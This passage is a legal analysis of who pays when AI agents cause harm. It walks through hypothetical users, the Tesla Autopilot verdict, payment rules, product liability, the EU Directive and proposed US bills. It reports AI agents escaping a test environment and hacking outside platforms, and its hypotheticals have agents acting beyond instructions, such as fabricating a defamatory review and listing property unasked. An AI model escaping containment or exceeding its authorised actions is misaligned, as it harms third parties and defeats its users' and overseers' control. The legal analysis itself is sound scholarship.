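Courts have more experience with inattentive drivers than with inattentive users of AI agents. In April 2019, a driver named McGee was in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot on. The system could steer and control the car's speed, but McGee was supposed to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It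 hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Benavides' family and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Their experts criticized the company for letting drivers use Autopilot on that road and said the system should have used a camera to check the driver's attention, instead of relying on his hands being on the wheel. Tesla (2025) replied that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. McGee testified he had expected Autopilot to help him if he made a mistake (*Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*).

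The jury blamed both of them. Under the rules of comparative fault, a jury can divide responsibility for a loss into percentages. As Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains, it put 67 percent on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was:

$129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a report on the CarComplaints website, puts Tesla's total at $242.57 million. Tesla did not have to pay the other $86.43 million in compensation, which corresponds to McGee's share. The jury could assign McGee a percentage of the fault even though he had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

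Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that the law does not require foolproof products. It warns that companies will abandon useful safety features if juries punish them whenever a reckless customer misuses one.

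That is a serious objection to punishing Tesla with $200 million, but a weaker one to making it pay part of the compensation. Tesla sold a system that made it easier for drivers to look away, and it knew that some of them would. If McGee's carelessness had removed all of Tesla's responsibility, the company would have had less reason to find out whether drivers were watching. The verdict also shows that this reasoning does not fully excuse users, since the jury gave McGee two-thirds of the blame even though he expected Autopilot to catch his mistakes.

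### The British user-in-charge

Britain has a different rule for cars that can drive themselves without supervision. Under sections 46 and 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone in the vehicle who could control it but is not doing so while an authorized self-driving feature is on. She "does not commit an offence" through the way the vehicle drives, so the police cannot prosecute her if it runs a red light. Instead, each vehicle must have an authorized company responsible for how it drives, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* explains.

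The protection covers only criminal liability, and it was not yet in force when Parliament passed the Act in May 2024. Compensation is covered by the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to prove what the person in the driver's seat was looking at.

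The 2024 Act followed a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*). The commissions were concerned that people find it hard to watch a machine passively and then react quickly when it fails. They thought it unfair to prosecute someone for a driving mistake made by a system she had no duty to monitor.

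They therefore wanted a clear line between two kinds of technology. If a car needs somebody to watch the road, it only assists the driver, who remains responsible. A self-driving car must be safe even if nobody is watching. Its user can read a book, but she must stay awake, and she must take over if the car gives her a clear warning and enough time to respond. She also keeps the duties the car cannot perform, such as insuring it and making sure children wear seat belts.

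Personal AI agents blur this distinction. OpenAI advertises its dots as able to "handle everything," and then asks users to approve the dots' actions. Under the British approach, a provider would have to either sell an assistant that needs constant supervision, and say so in its advertising, or take responsibility for ordinary work and interrupt the user only when her judgment is necessary. It would be fair to expect Dana to read a warning such as "This post accuses a named business of fraud. Is it true?"

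The comparison has limits. A public authority has to approve a self-driving car before anyone can use it, and the owner has to insure it. An AI agent needs neither approval nor insurance. A car also has a fairly well-defined job, whereas an agent may both order groceries and write to a landlord. That range would make it hard to certify an agent as safe for everything it might do.

### Rules for bank accounts and credit cards

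American payment law also relies on people to check their transactions, but by reviewing a monthly statement rather than approving each one. This suits Dana better than George.

Under Regulation E, a federal rule covering electronic payments from bank accounts, a customer has 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorized payment on it. If he misses the deadline, he can be liable for later unauthorized payments that the bank proves it could have stopped had he reported the first one in time. The bank must allow a reasonable extension if extenuating circumstances, such as a hospital stay, caused the delay.

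Under the regulation's official commentary, a bank cannot use a customer's negligence to make him pay more than the regulation allows, even if he wrote his PIN on his debit card.

But he gets it only if the payment was unauthorized, meaning that someone else started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. A payment does not count as unauthorized if it was made by someone to whom the customer has given access to his account. If he lends his debit card to a nephew to buy milk, and the nephew buys a television, the customer is fully liable to the bank. He remains liable for the nephew's purchases until he tells the bank that the nephew no longer has permission.

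The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply when the person using the card has apparent authority. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an assistant obtained a company credit card without permission and ran up large bills. A federal appeals court held that the employer was protected until it had a reasonable chance to examine the first statement. After that, its failure to examine the statements gave the assistant apparent authority for later charges.

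*Minskoff* could matter to Maya's parent. If Maya copied the card number secretly, the parent should owe the card company no more than $50 for the first tickets. But if similar charges had appeared for months and the parent had paid each bill without checking it, the card company would argue that the parent had made the charges look authorized. *Minskoff* involved a business, which could have told someone to check the statements, and a judge might be more lenient with a family.

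None of these rules was written for software that acts for a customer. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* gives the example of an AI agent that misunderstands its user and buys a more expensive product. The user may call the charge unauthorized, while the bank and the seller call it valid. The law firm expects companies to do better in these disputes if they can show what the user's instructions were. In April 2026, National Law Review's *Agentic AI Commerce* still listed liability for an agent's unauthorized purchases among the legal issues for retailers to consider.

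### George's $9,800 and the bank

Suppose that George's seven monthly payments of $1,400 were unauthorized, that the bank sent the first statement at the end of month one, and that nobody complained until the end of month seven. The 60 days would run out at about the end of month three. The bank would have to refund the first three payments, or $4,200. George would be liable for the last four:

4 × $1,400 = $5,600

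George's daughter could argue that his dementia was an extenuating circumstance. Dementia fits the purpose of the extension at least as well as a hospital stay does, because George could not understand the statements when they came. If the bank had to extend the deadline until she found the bottles in his garage, it would have to refund the whole $9,800.

The bank's stronger argument is that the payments were not unauthorized. George gave the provider access to his account while he was well, and he never told the bank to stop accepting its payments. On that view, he is in the same position as the man who lent his card to his nephew, and he bears the full $9,800 loss even if the agent went beyond his instructions. If a court instead treats the agent as George's tool, the result is the same, because George made the payments himself.

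George's daughter could reply that he no longer had the capacity to authorize anything when the payments went through. But the exception depends on whether he gave access, and he gave it while he was well. The bank could add that he benefited from the payments because he received the supplements. She could dispute that benefit if the supplements were worthless to him, though he used some of them.

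So the bank probably won't have to bear any of the loss. George can still try to cancel the orders and recover the money from the supplement company, since Regulation E decides only what he can claim from his bank. Once his daughter has legal power to act for him and tells the bank that the provider no longer has permission, the bank should have to refund an eighth payment if the agent makes one.

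This is a poor result for a rule meant to protect people from losses they could not easily prevent. The exception makes sense for the nephew, because the customer knows him and can ask for the card back, but it makes less sense for an agent that keeps paying after its user has forgotten it exists. A bank could fix part of the problem by asking customers to renew an agent's access every few months and by allowing a relative to receive a copy of the statement.

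### When is inattention a choice?

George and Dana both failed to check their agents, but only Dana could have done better by trying. George might have read every statement and still not understood that he was paying for the same supplements again. It makes more sense to hold him responsible for the settings he chose when he was well, though healthy people often forget to plan for dementia.

Courts do not always make this distinction. An adult's dementia generally does not excuse him for carelessly injuring someone else. But courts have often been more forgiving when a person with a mental disability is the victim and the defendant argues that he failed to protect himself. If George sued the provider for negligence, he would have a good argument that his failure to read the statements should not reduce his damages.

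Dana is hard to classify because choosing a setting is different from staying alert through 60 prompts. Choosing a setting is a single decision, and a healthy adult can fairly answer for it. If Dana selects "Allow all actions" despite a label warning of elevated risk, she has accepted some of that risk. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment did not decide to become worse at noticing dangerous commands as the session went on.

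However, Dana never read any of the prompts, so she cannot use evidence about tired reviewers to excuse her first approval of the morning. The fairer test is whether one honest look at the prompt would have revealed the problem. If the prompt showed the full review, and the review accused the builder of abandoning her kitchen halfway through, she would have known at once that it was false. If the prompt said only "Post review?" and hid the text behind a link, more of the fault lies with whoever designed the prompt.

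A provider that asks users to approve every click teaches them to approve without reading, and then has a record of their approval to use against them. It should not be able to improve its legal position by adding prompts it knows people will ignore.

### Dana's $15,000

In most American states, a private person such as the builder must show at least that the defendant was careless about whether the statement was true. Dana published the review by approving it, and a careful person would have read an accusation against a named business before posting it. The builder therefore has a reasonable claim against her. He may also have one against the provider, depending on other law. Suppose he does, and that a jury can divide the fault between Dana and the provider.

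If the jury used the percentages from *Benavides*, Dana would owe 67 percent, or $10,050, and the provider would owe $4,950. That seems too harsh on her. McGee was pressing the accelerator while looking at the floor, which every driver knows is dangerous. Dana tapped a button that the provider had put in front of her, and the agent had invented the accusation. If she could have read the full text, a third of the blame, or $5,000, would be more reasonable. If the prompt hid the text, her share should be smaller still.

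The amount the builder collects depends on the state. Some states make each defendant pay only its own share, as Florida did with Tesla. If he sued only Dana there, she could ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the provider, and he would have to recover that part from the provider separately. In other states he can collect the full $15,000 from either of them, and the one who pays can seek the other's share. Some states divide fault only in negligence claims and may not do so for defamation.

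The same carelessness affects Dana differently when she is the one asking for money. Suppose she sues the provider over the $3,200 trip, and the court accepts that a misleading prompt contributed to her loss. If she was 40 percent at fault, her damages would fall to $1,920. If she was 60 percent at fault, most states would bar her claim because she was mostly to blame for her loss. Her claim might fail before the court divides fault, since the provider's terms may limit it and her loss is purely financial.

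## When must the maker pay under existing product liability law?

The builder whom Dana's agent defamed may want the provider to share his $15,000 loss, but he needs a legal ground for suing it. Product liability is one possible ground, because it makes companies pay people injured by their defective products, including people who never bought them. The victim usually has to prove that the product was defective, not that a particular engineer was careless. But courts developed this law for things like exploding bottles and collapsing ladders, and they still apply it mainly to physical injuries and damaged property.

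### Three kinds of defect

American product liability is mostly state law. Most states recognize the three kinds of defect that the American Law Institute described in its 1998 Restatement on the subject.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as when one ladder in 10,000 leaves the factory with a cracked rung. This kind of defect is rare in software because the copies are identical, though a corrupted update that reached only some accounts might qualify. An AI agent that makes a strange decision is usually running the software its provider meant to release.

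A design defect affects every copy. In many states the victim must propose a reasonable alternative design, a change that would have reduced a foreseeable risk and whose absence made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the added safety against the cost and against what users would lose. A victim could propose that Maya's agent should have waited ten seconds before reloading a page that returned an error. This proposal is strong because customers would barely notice the delay. Having an employee phone the user before every purchase would also prevent mistakes, but it would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

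Other states ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to require victims to prove that a safer design was possible. That helps victims who cannot see the provider's code, but nobody knows what an ordinary consumer expects of a kind of product that went on sale three months ago.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. The victim has to show that a better warning would have changed what happened. Dana reads nothing on her screen, so she would struggle to prove this.

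### Children and confused adults as foreseeable users

A ladder with a cracked rung is defective no matter who climbs it. But when designing a product and writing its warnings, the maker has to consider who is likely to use it and what mistakes they are likely to make. Misuse does not excuse the maker if it was foreseeable.

Courts disagree about whether makers are liable when people they never intended as users cause harm with a product. In *Griggs v. BIC* (1992), a three-year-old used a disposable lighter to set fire to his baby stepbrother's bedding. A federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law rejected the strict liability claim because BIC had intended its lighters for adults. It allowed a negligence claim because BIC could foresee that children would get hold of them. An age limit of 18 might therefore protect an AI agent's provider from strict liability but not from a negligence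 claim.

A case like George's is easier to foresee, because providers sell AI agents to adults of all ages and some of those adults will develop dementia. Under a reasonable alternative design, the provider might ask each new user to name someone to alert when spending rises sharply. A case like Dana's is also easy to foresee, since most testers in Anthropic's own experiment approved a plainly dangerous command.

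Warnings work badly for users who cannot understand them, so Maya's lawyer would do better to argue that the provider should have warned her parent, and George's lawyer that the provider should have changed the design. Under the 1998 Restatement, a maker generally cannot substitute a warning for a safer design it could reasonably have adopted.

### Supplying a product to someone unfit to use it

Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts covers anyone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously because of "youth, inexperience, or otherwise." It is the basis of negligent entrustment claims against parents, but it also applies to companies. In *Moning v. Alfono* (1977), an 11-year-old fired a slingshot pellet that blinded a 12-year-old playmate in one eye. The Michigan Supreme Court let a jury decide whether the companies that made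 and sold the slingshot were careless in marketing it directly to children.

A provider that bans children and receives a false birthday is in a better position than the slingshot companies. But if its age-estimation software had classified Maya as a child and the provider left her agent running, she would have strong evidence that the provider had reason to know her age. This could discourage providers from estimating age at all, unless courts also ask what a provider would have learned from a reasonable check.

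George was well when he signed up, so the provider will argue that it supplied the agent to a competent man. That argument would work for a shop that sold him a chainsaw, because the shop hands it over once. But the provider runs George's agent every day and could stop at any time, so a court could reasonably treat the supply as continuing. The court would then have to decide, as in agency law, whether the provider has reason to know something that only its software has processed.

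Even if George won both arguments, he would not recover his $9,800 under § 390, because it covers only physical harm. Its text also refers to a "chattel," which normally means a physical object.

### Do American courts treat AI software as a product?

The Restatement excludes services from product liability, and a provider can plausibly argue that an agent running errands from the provider's own computers is a service. The best-known ruling on AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), concerns a chatbot app called Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to fictional characters on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of the claims she considered go ahead.

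The company argued that the app was a service and that free-speech law protected the chatbot's words. Conway separated the app's content from its design. Garcia could not use product liability to challenge what the characters said, because courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. But she also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and Conway held that the app was a product for claims about design choices like these.

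Conway cited *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product. The victim, who was hit by a Lyft driver, blamed the app for distracting the driver. The case is useful to outsiders because the victim was not using the app. Conway acknowledged that courts disagree about online platforms. In 2023, a California state court considered Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in California allowed product claims about particular features of social media.

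Conway also held that Garcia had alleged enough to support a negligence claim, because the company had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. On warnings, Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The company's founders objected that she had not shown a habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's use of technology, but Conway did not require her to show this.

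When she ruled, Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. She said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties then settled on confidential terms, and other courts are free to disagree with her ruling.

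OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product" (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The number of cases is growing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A California man with bipolar disorder, whose case may be more relevant to users like George, alleges that ChatGPT lacked safeguards and drove him deeper into his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

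AI agents probably fit Conway's distinction better than chatbots do, because ordering the wrong pills does not express an idea. The law firm Baker McKenzie similarly argues that agents bring AI under laws about conduct as well as laws about content. Dana's false review is an exception, because the builder lost work over what the review said. The builder would have to base a product liability claim on a design choice, such as a prompt that hid the text from Dana.

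### Why American law leaves out most financial losses

Under the economic loss rule, a victim who has lost only money usually cannot recover under product liability or negligence, even if the AI agent is a defective product. For example, a cyclist with a broken leg can claim lost wages because they follow from the injury, but a shopkeeper who loses sales because the accident closed the street usually cannot recover them.

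Courts give different reasons for the rule depending on who is suing. A buyer could have bargained for a warranty, so the US Supreme Court held in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986) that contract law should deal with a commercial product that damages only itself. When the person suing is a stranger who had no chance to bargain, courts worry about unlimited claims. In 2019, California's Supreme Court held that local businesses could not recover in negligence for the customers they lost when a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes.

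The small ticket seller is in much the same position as those businesses. Its argument is slightly better because Maya's agent overloaded one website rather than emptying a neighborhood. But the website presumably worked again once the agent stopped, so the seller cannot easily claim property damage.

The six losses in the three cases add up to:

$1,400 + $8,000 + $9,800 + $6,000 + $3,200 + $15,000 = $43,400

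Product liability would probably not compensate any of these losses. Maya, George and Dana spent money on things they did not need. The boat is undamaged, and the dispute is about who owns it. The builder lost work because of what was said. Users can try suing under contract or consumer law, though the provider's disclaimers may limit their claims, but the builder and the small seller have no contract with the provider.

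The result changes if somebody is physically hurt. Suppose the supplements had damaged George's liver. He could claim his medical costs from the provider if he proved that a safer design would have stopped the orders. The savings he spent on those same supplements would be harder to recover.

### The EU's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It applies to products first marketed after December 8, 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. It defines software as a product, whether or not the user pays for it, and so avoids the uncertainty about software in American law.

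The recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) explain that products include software that runs in the cloud. Information is still not a product, so the builder would have trouble in Europe as well.

A company that puts its name on an AI agent counts as the agent's manufacturer. If a separate developer supplied a defective model for the agent, the victim can claim the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU. None of these companies can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim.

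#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, the needs of the group it is intended for, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, foreseeable use includes reasonable misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children or of a machine operator who loses concentration. These examples come close to describing Maya and Dana. George belongs to the intended group if the provider markets the agent to older people.

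Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable for harm from a product it designed with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour." A provider therefore gains little by proving that nobody predicted what its agent would do. The provider can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect at any time while it controlled the product, though countries can remove this defense in some cases.

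#### Control after release

Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. The Directive removes this defense if the defect came from software under the maker's control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which providers of AI agents can do every day.

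Updates can also bring older agents under the new rules. An agent first marketed in October 2026 normally remains under the old law. But if an update changes the agent's purpose in a way the maker's original risk assessment did not foresee, and adds to the danger, the recitals treat the agent as newly marketed. An update that let an email assistant spend money might qualify.

#### Proving the case

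The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the victim shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or that it didn't comply with a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

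If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut each presumption. Lara Bruchhausen, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *German businesses must assess product liability frameworks ahead of EU deadline*, calls these rules "arguably the most consequential part of the new framework."

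In *Benavides*, the Florida jury reduced Tesla's share of the compensation because the driver was careless. Under the Directive, if a defective agent injures an outsider, the provider owes the outsider full compensation even if the user's carelessness contributed. A court can reduce the award only for the fault of the victim or of someone for whom the victim is responsible. So if Maya misused an agent and it injured her parent, the parent might receive less.

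#### What the Directive covers

Victims can recover for death, bodily injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also recover for damage to other property, unless they used it only for work. The new law drops the old €500 deductible for property damage, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The Directive also covers the destruction of data that the victim does not use professionally, but this coverage is narrow. Summer Yue, whose OpenClaw agent deleted emails from her inbox, could not claim for work emails or for anything she could restore free from a backup. OpenClaw is also free open-source software, which the Directive exempts unless somebody supplies it commercially.

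The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, which excludes Maya's tickets, George's supplements and Dana's trip. If the ticket seller is a company, its claim also fails because only human beings can claim compensation under the Directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from its AI agent, and the Directive does not require the bank to repay them. National law may still do so, as French tort law does for some financial losses.

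#### Are the member states ready?

Each member state has until December 9, 2026, to put the Directive into its own law. The German parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria is late. Januschewsky reported on December 4 that the Austrian government had not yet sent parliament a bill. In January, Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* described progress in France, Germany, Italy and Spain as fragmented.

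Delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. An Austrian injured by an AI agent before the new law takes effect would have to rely on existing Austrian law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible. England has left the EU and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which does not clearly cover software sold on its own.

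### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted as AB 316, has barred one defense in lawsuits alleging that AI caused harm. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Hardly anyone had tried that argument. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, cites Air Canada's chatbot case as one attempt and reports no known case in which the argument succeeded. The statute also creates no new liability, so a victim still has to prove negligence, a product defect or some other wrong.

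TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still present such evidence.

The word "used" covers Maya, George and Dana as well as the companies. Maya could not defend herself by saying that the agent overloaded the website on its own, but she could still contest foreseeability by arguing that a twelve-year-old had no reason to expect the overload. The two arguments rest on the same facts, and a judge would have to explain the difference to a jury.

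The case of George's boat is harder. If his agent listed the boat without being asked, George would say he never intended a sale, and conversion requires that intent. His brother could reply that this is the forbidden defense in other words. George has the better argument, because he would be denying something his brother must prove rather than blaming the software, but the statute does not settle the question.

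Dana and the provider can still blame each other for the false review, but neither can ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the agent, because the statute preserves evidence about the fault of a "person or entity," and software is neither. This helps the builder, because a jury might otherwise assign half of his loss to the agent, which has no money to pay him.

### The makers' objections

AI companies object that product liability suits a machine with one job better than a general-purpose tool, because no company can test every task users might give it. OpenAI argued similarly that it could not have known the user's plans in the Florida State shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That is a serious defense when somebody misuses ordinary information. It is weaker for an AI agent's purchases and posts, because the provider decides what the agent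 can do and when it must ask permission. A victim doesn't have to show that the provider foresaw a request for concert tickets, only that it should have foreseen an agent reloading a failing page thousands of times.

Companies also point out that many of them contribute to one product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists this among the main obstacles to product liability for AI, along with systems that nobody can interpret and that change after release. If another company connected a sound model to a bank account without a spending limit, the model's developer can fairly say that it should not pay. American law partly supports this argument, since the maker of a sound component is generally liable only if it substantially participated in building that component into the defective product.

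Google argued in *Garcia* that it was a separate company and had not made the app. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the court found that Google's alleged involvement supported the theory that it had helped integrate its models into the product. The Directive is fairer to victims because it lets them collect from one liable company, which can then pursue the others. The companies, unlike the victim, have the contracts and technical records needed to divide the liability among themselves.

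*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, considers several possible outcomes, including that lawsuits destroy the industry. This outcome is unlikely for shopping agents, at least under present law. Most of their mistakes cost people money, and the economic loss rule seldom lets people recover such losses from the maker through product liability.

The makers' best argument is that a company that excludes children should not have to pay when a child lies about her age. But providers know that some children will type a false birthday, and the missing age check in *Garcia* was one of the alleged defects. Age-estimation software can identify most twelve-year-olds, so a victim can propose it as a reasonable alternative design, though it would reduce users' privacy and wrongly block some adults. If Maya's parent passed the age check and then handed her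 the phone, the provider would have a much better defense.

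## What would the proposed liability laws change?

Under current American law, product liability would probably cover none of the $43,400 lost in the three cases. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would make it easier to collect from AI companies, and some could make users liable too. None has become law, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

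### Is a new law necessary?

The debate in 2026 has mostly been about hacking rather than shopping. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before a Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, AI companies had disclosed several other cases of their models hacking outside companies or government websites.

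The Trump administration thinks existing liability law is enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress AI would be safest if its creators were "liable for what they build and generate." David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, also prefers existing law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that President Trump also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

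Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, disagrees. Stanciuc reports his warning that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." The main federal hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

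Maya's case supports Weil's argument, although nobody in it did anything like a crime. Bessent's principle would make the provider cover the small seller's $8,000 loss, which the seller probably has to bear under existing law. The builder is better off because he can at least sue Dana.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a position between these two at the September hearing. He praised the flexibility of the common law and thought state tort law and the FTC could hold AI companies accountable, but he still encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

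### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle whether an AI agent is a product or a service. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

A victim could win by proving that the developer was careless in designing the system, gave inadequate warnings, or broke an express promise about it. The developer would also be strictly liable if the system was defective and "unreasonably dangerous" when somebody used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

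The bill's definition of harm would matter most in the three cases, because it includes "financial or reputational injury." That would remove the economic loss rule as an obstacle to these claims. George could seek his $9,800 from the developer, and the builder could seek his $15,000, even though neither suffered a physical injury. They would still have to prove that something was wrong with the agent or its warnings.

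To prove careless design, the victim would usually have to show a reasonable alternative, such as making Maya's agent wait before reloading a failing page. A court could also infer a defect from the accident itself if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect. The small seller might use this inference, since a well-designed shopping agent does not normally shut down a website.

The bill is less suited to software that changes after release. Its design rule concerns risks "at the time of sale or distribution." Suppose George's agent handled money sensibly when he subscribed, and an update two years later made it reorder supplements every month. The provider could argue that there was no defect when it supplied the agent. George could reply that each update is a new distribution, but a court would have to decide. The EU's Directive avoids this problem by covering defects caused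 by updates under the maker's control.

If the small ticket seller is incorporated, it might not be able to sue under the bill and might have to persuade an attorney general to sue instead. The bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer," but the section on lawsuits gives the right to sue to government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals. "Individual" presumably does not mean a company, because elsewhere the bill defines a "person" to include individuals and corporations. This looks like an oversight that Congress could correct by adding a word.

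Bexis (2025), writing on a blog about drug and device litigation, describes the bill as setting a minimum that states can go beyond. A state that already lets companies sue for lost sales could therefore keep doing so.

### What it would do for children and people who lack capacity

Developers would not have to warn about a risk that is open and obvious to the user. For a user under 18, a court would presume that a risk is not open and obvious. A provider might argue that anyone should realize an agent with a credit card might spend too much. That argument might succeed against Dana, but against Maya the provider would have to overcome the presumption.

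The presumption depends on who used the agent, not on who is suing, so the small seller could also rely on Maya's age. But it applies only to claims about warnings. The seller would still have to show that a better warning would have kept its website running, and a twelve-year-old who wants tickets might have ignored one. No similar presumption covers George, even though a risk obvious to most adults may not be obvious to him.

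The bill does give both of them more time to sue. A victim normally has four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That period does not run while the victim is "under a legal disability." If Maya learns of the problem at 12, she has until she turns 22.

George may never recover, so he might face no deadline. The definition requires a lack of capacity caused by "a mental illness or intellectual disability," or by being under 18. A developer could argue that dementia is a brain disease, not a mental illness or an intellectual disability. A court would probably reject such a narrow reading, but the drafters could prevent the argument by mentioning dementia.

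Under § 201, a developer or deployer could not use its terms to waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit its liability for harm the bill covers. This would help Dana more than Maya, who can probably cancel her agreement with the provider anyway. It might also let a child avoid the arbitration dispute that the girl in *K.F.C. v. Snap* lost. But the bill would still allow reasonable limits on liability, and providers would test how much they could limit it.

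### Could Maya or George have to stand in for the developer?

The bill's definition of "deployer" could make users like Maya and George worse off. It covers a person who uses or operates an AI system for somebody else or for "the person's own personal or commercial use," so all three users in the cases are deployers.

In most lawsuits this would do them little harm. Section 102 makes a deployer liable as a developer only if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Buying tickets is what a shopping agent is for, so Maya has not misused it, although the provider might argue that any use by a child violates its age limit. Dana was careless, but she did not intentionally misuse the agent.

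The danger is in § 302, which applies if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction, or otherwise out of the victim's reach. The deployer then "may be held liable" for as much as the developer would have owed. Suppose a startup built Maya's agent and then went bankrupt. The small seller (if it can sue at all) could ask the court to make Maya pay $8,000 for a design defect she had no part in, without having to prove that she was careless.

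Section 102(c) would not protect Maya when the developer is missing, which is when she needs protection. It provides that a deployer who licenses an AI system is not liable "solely by reason of ownership or use of the covered product," but the sentence begins with "Subject to section 302," which removes the protection in that case.

The indemnity rule would not protect her either. A deployer who pays in the developer's place could seek the money and her legal costs from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, she would join its other unpaid creditors. If it is abroad, she would have to pursue it there or find property it owns in the United States. The bill would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to start a lawsuit but would not guarantee payment.

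If OpenAI or Meta made the agent, the risk to Maya is small. The court would have to dismiss her from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, and she was not otherwise liable. Somebody would still have to file the motion for her.

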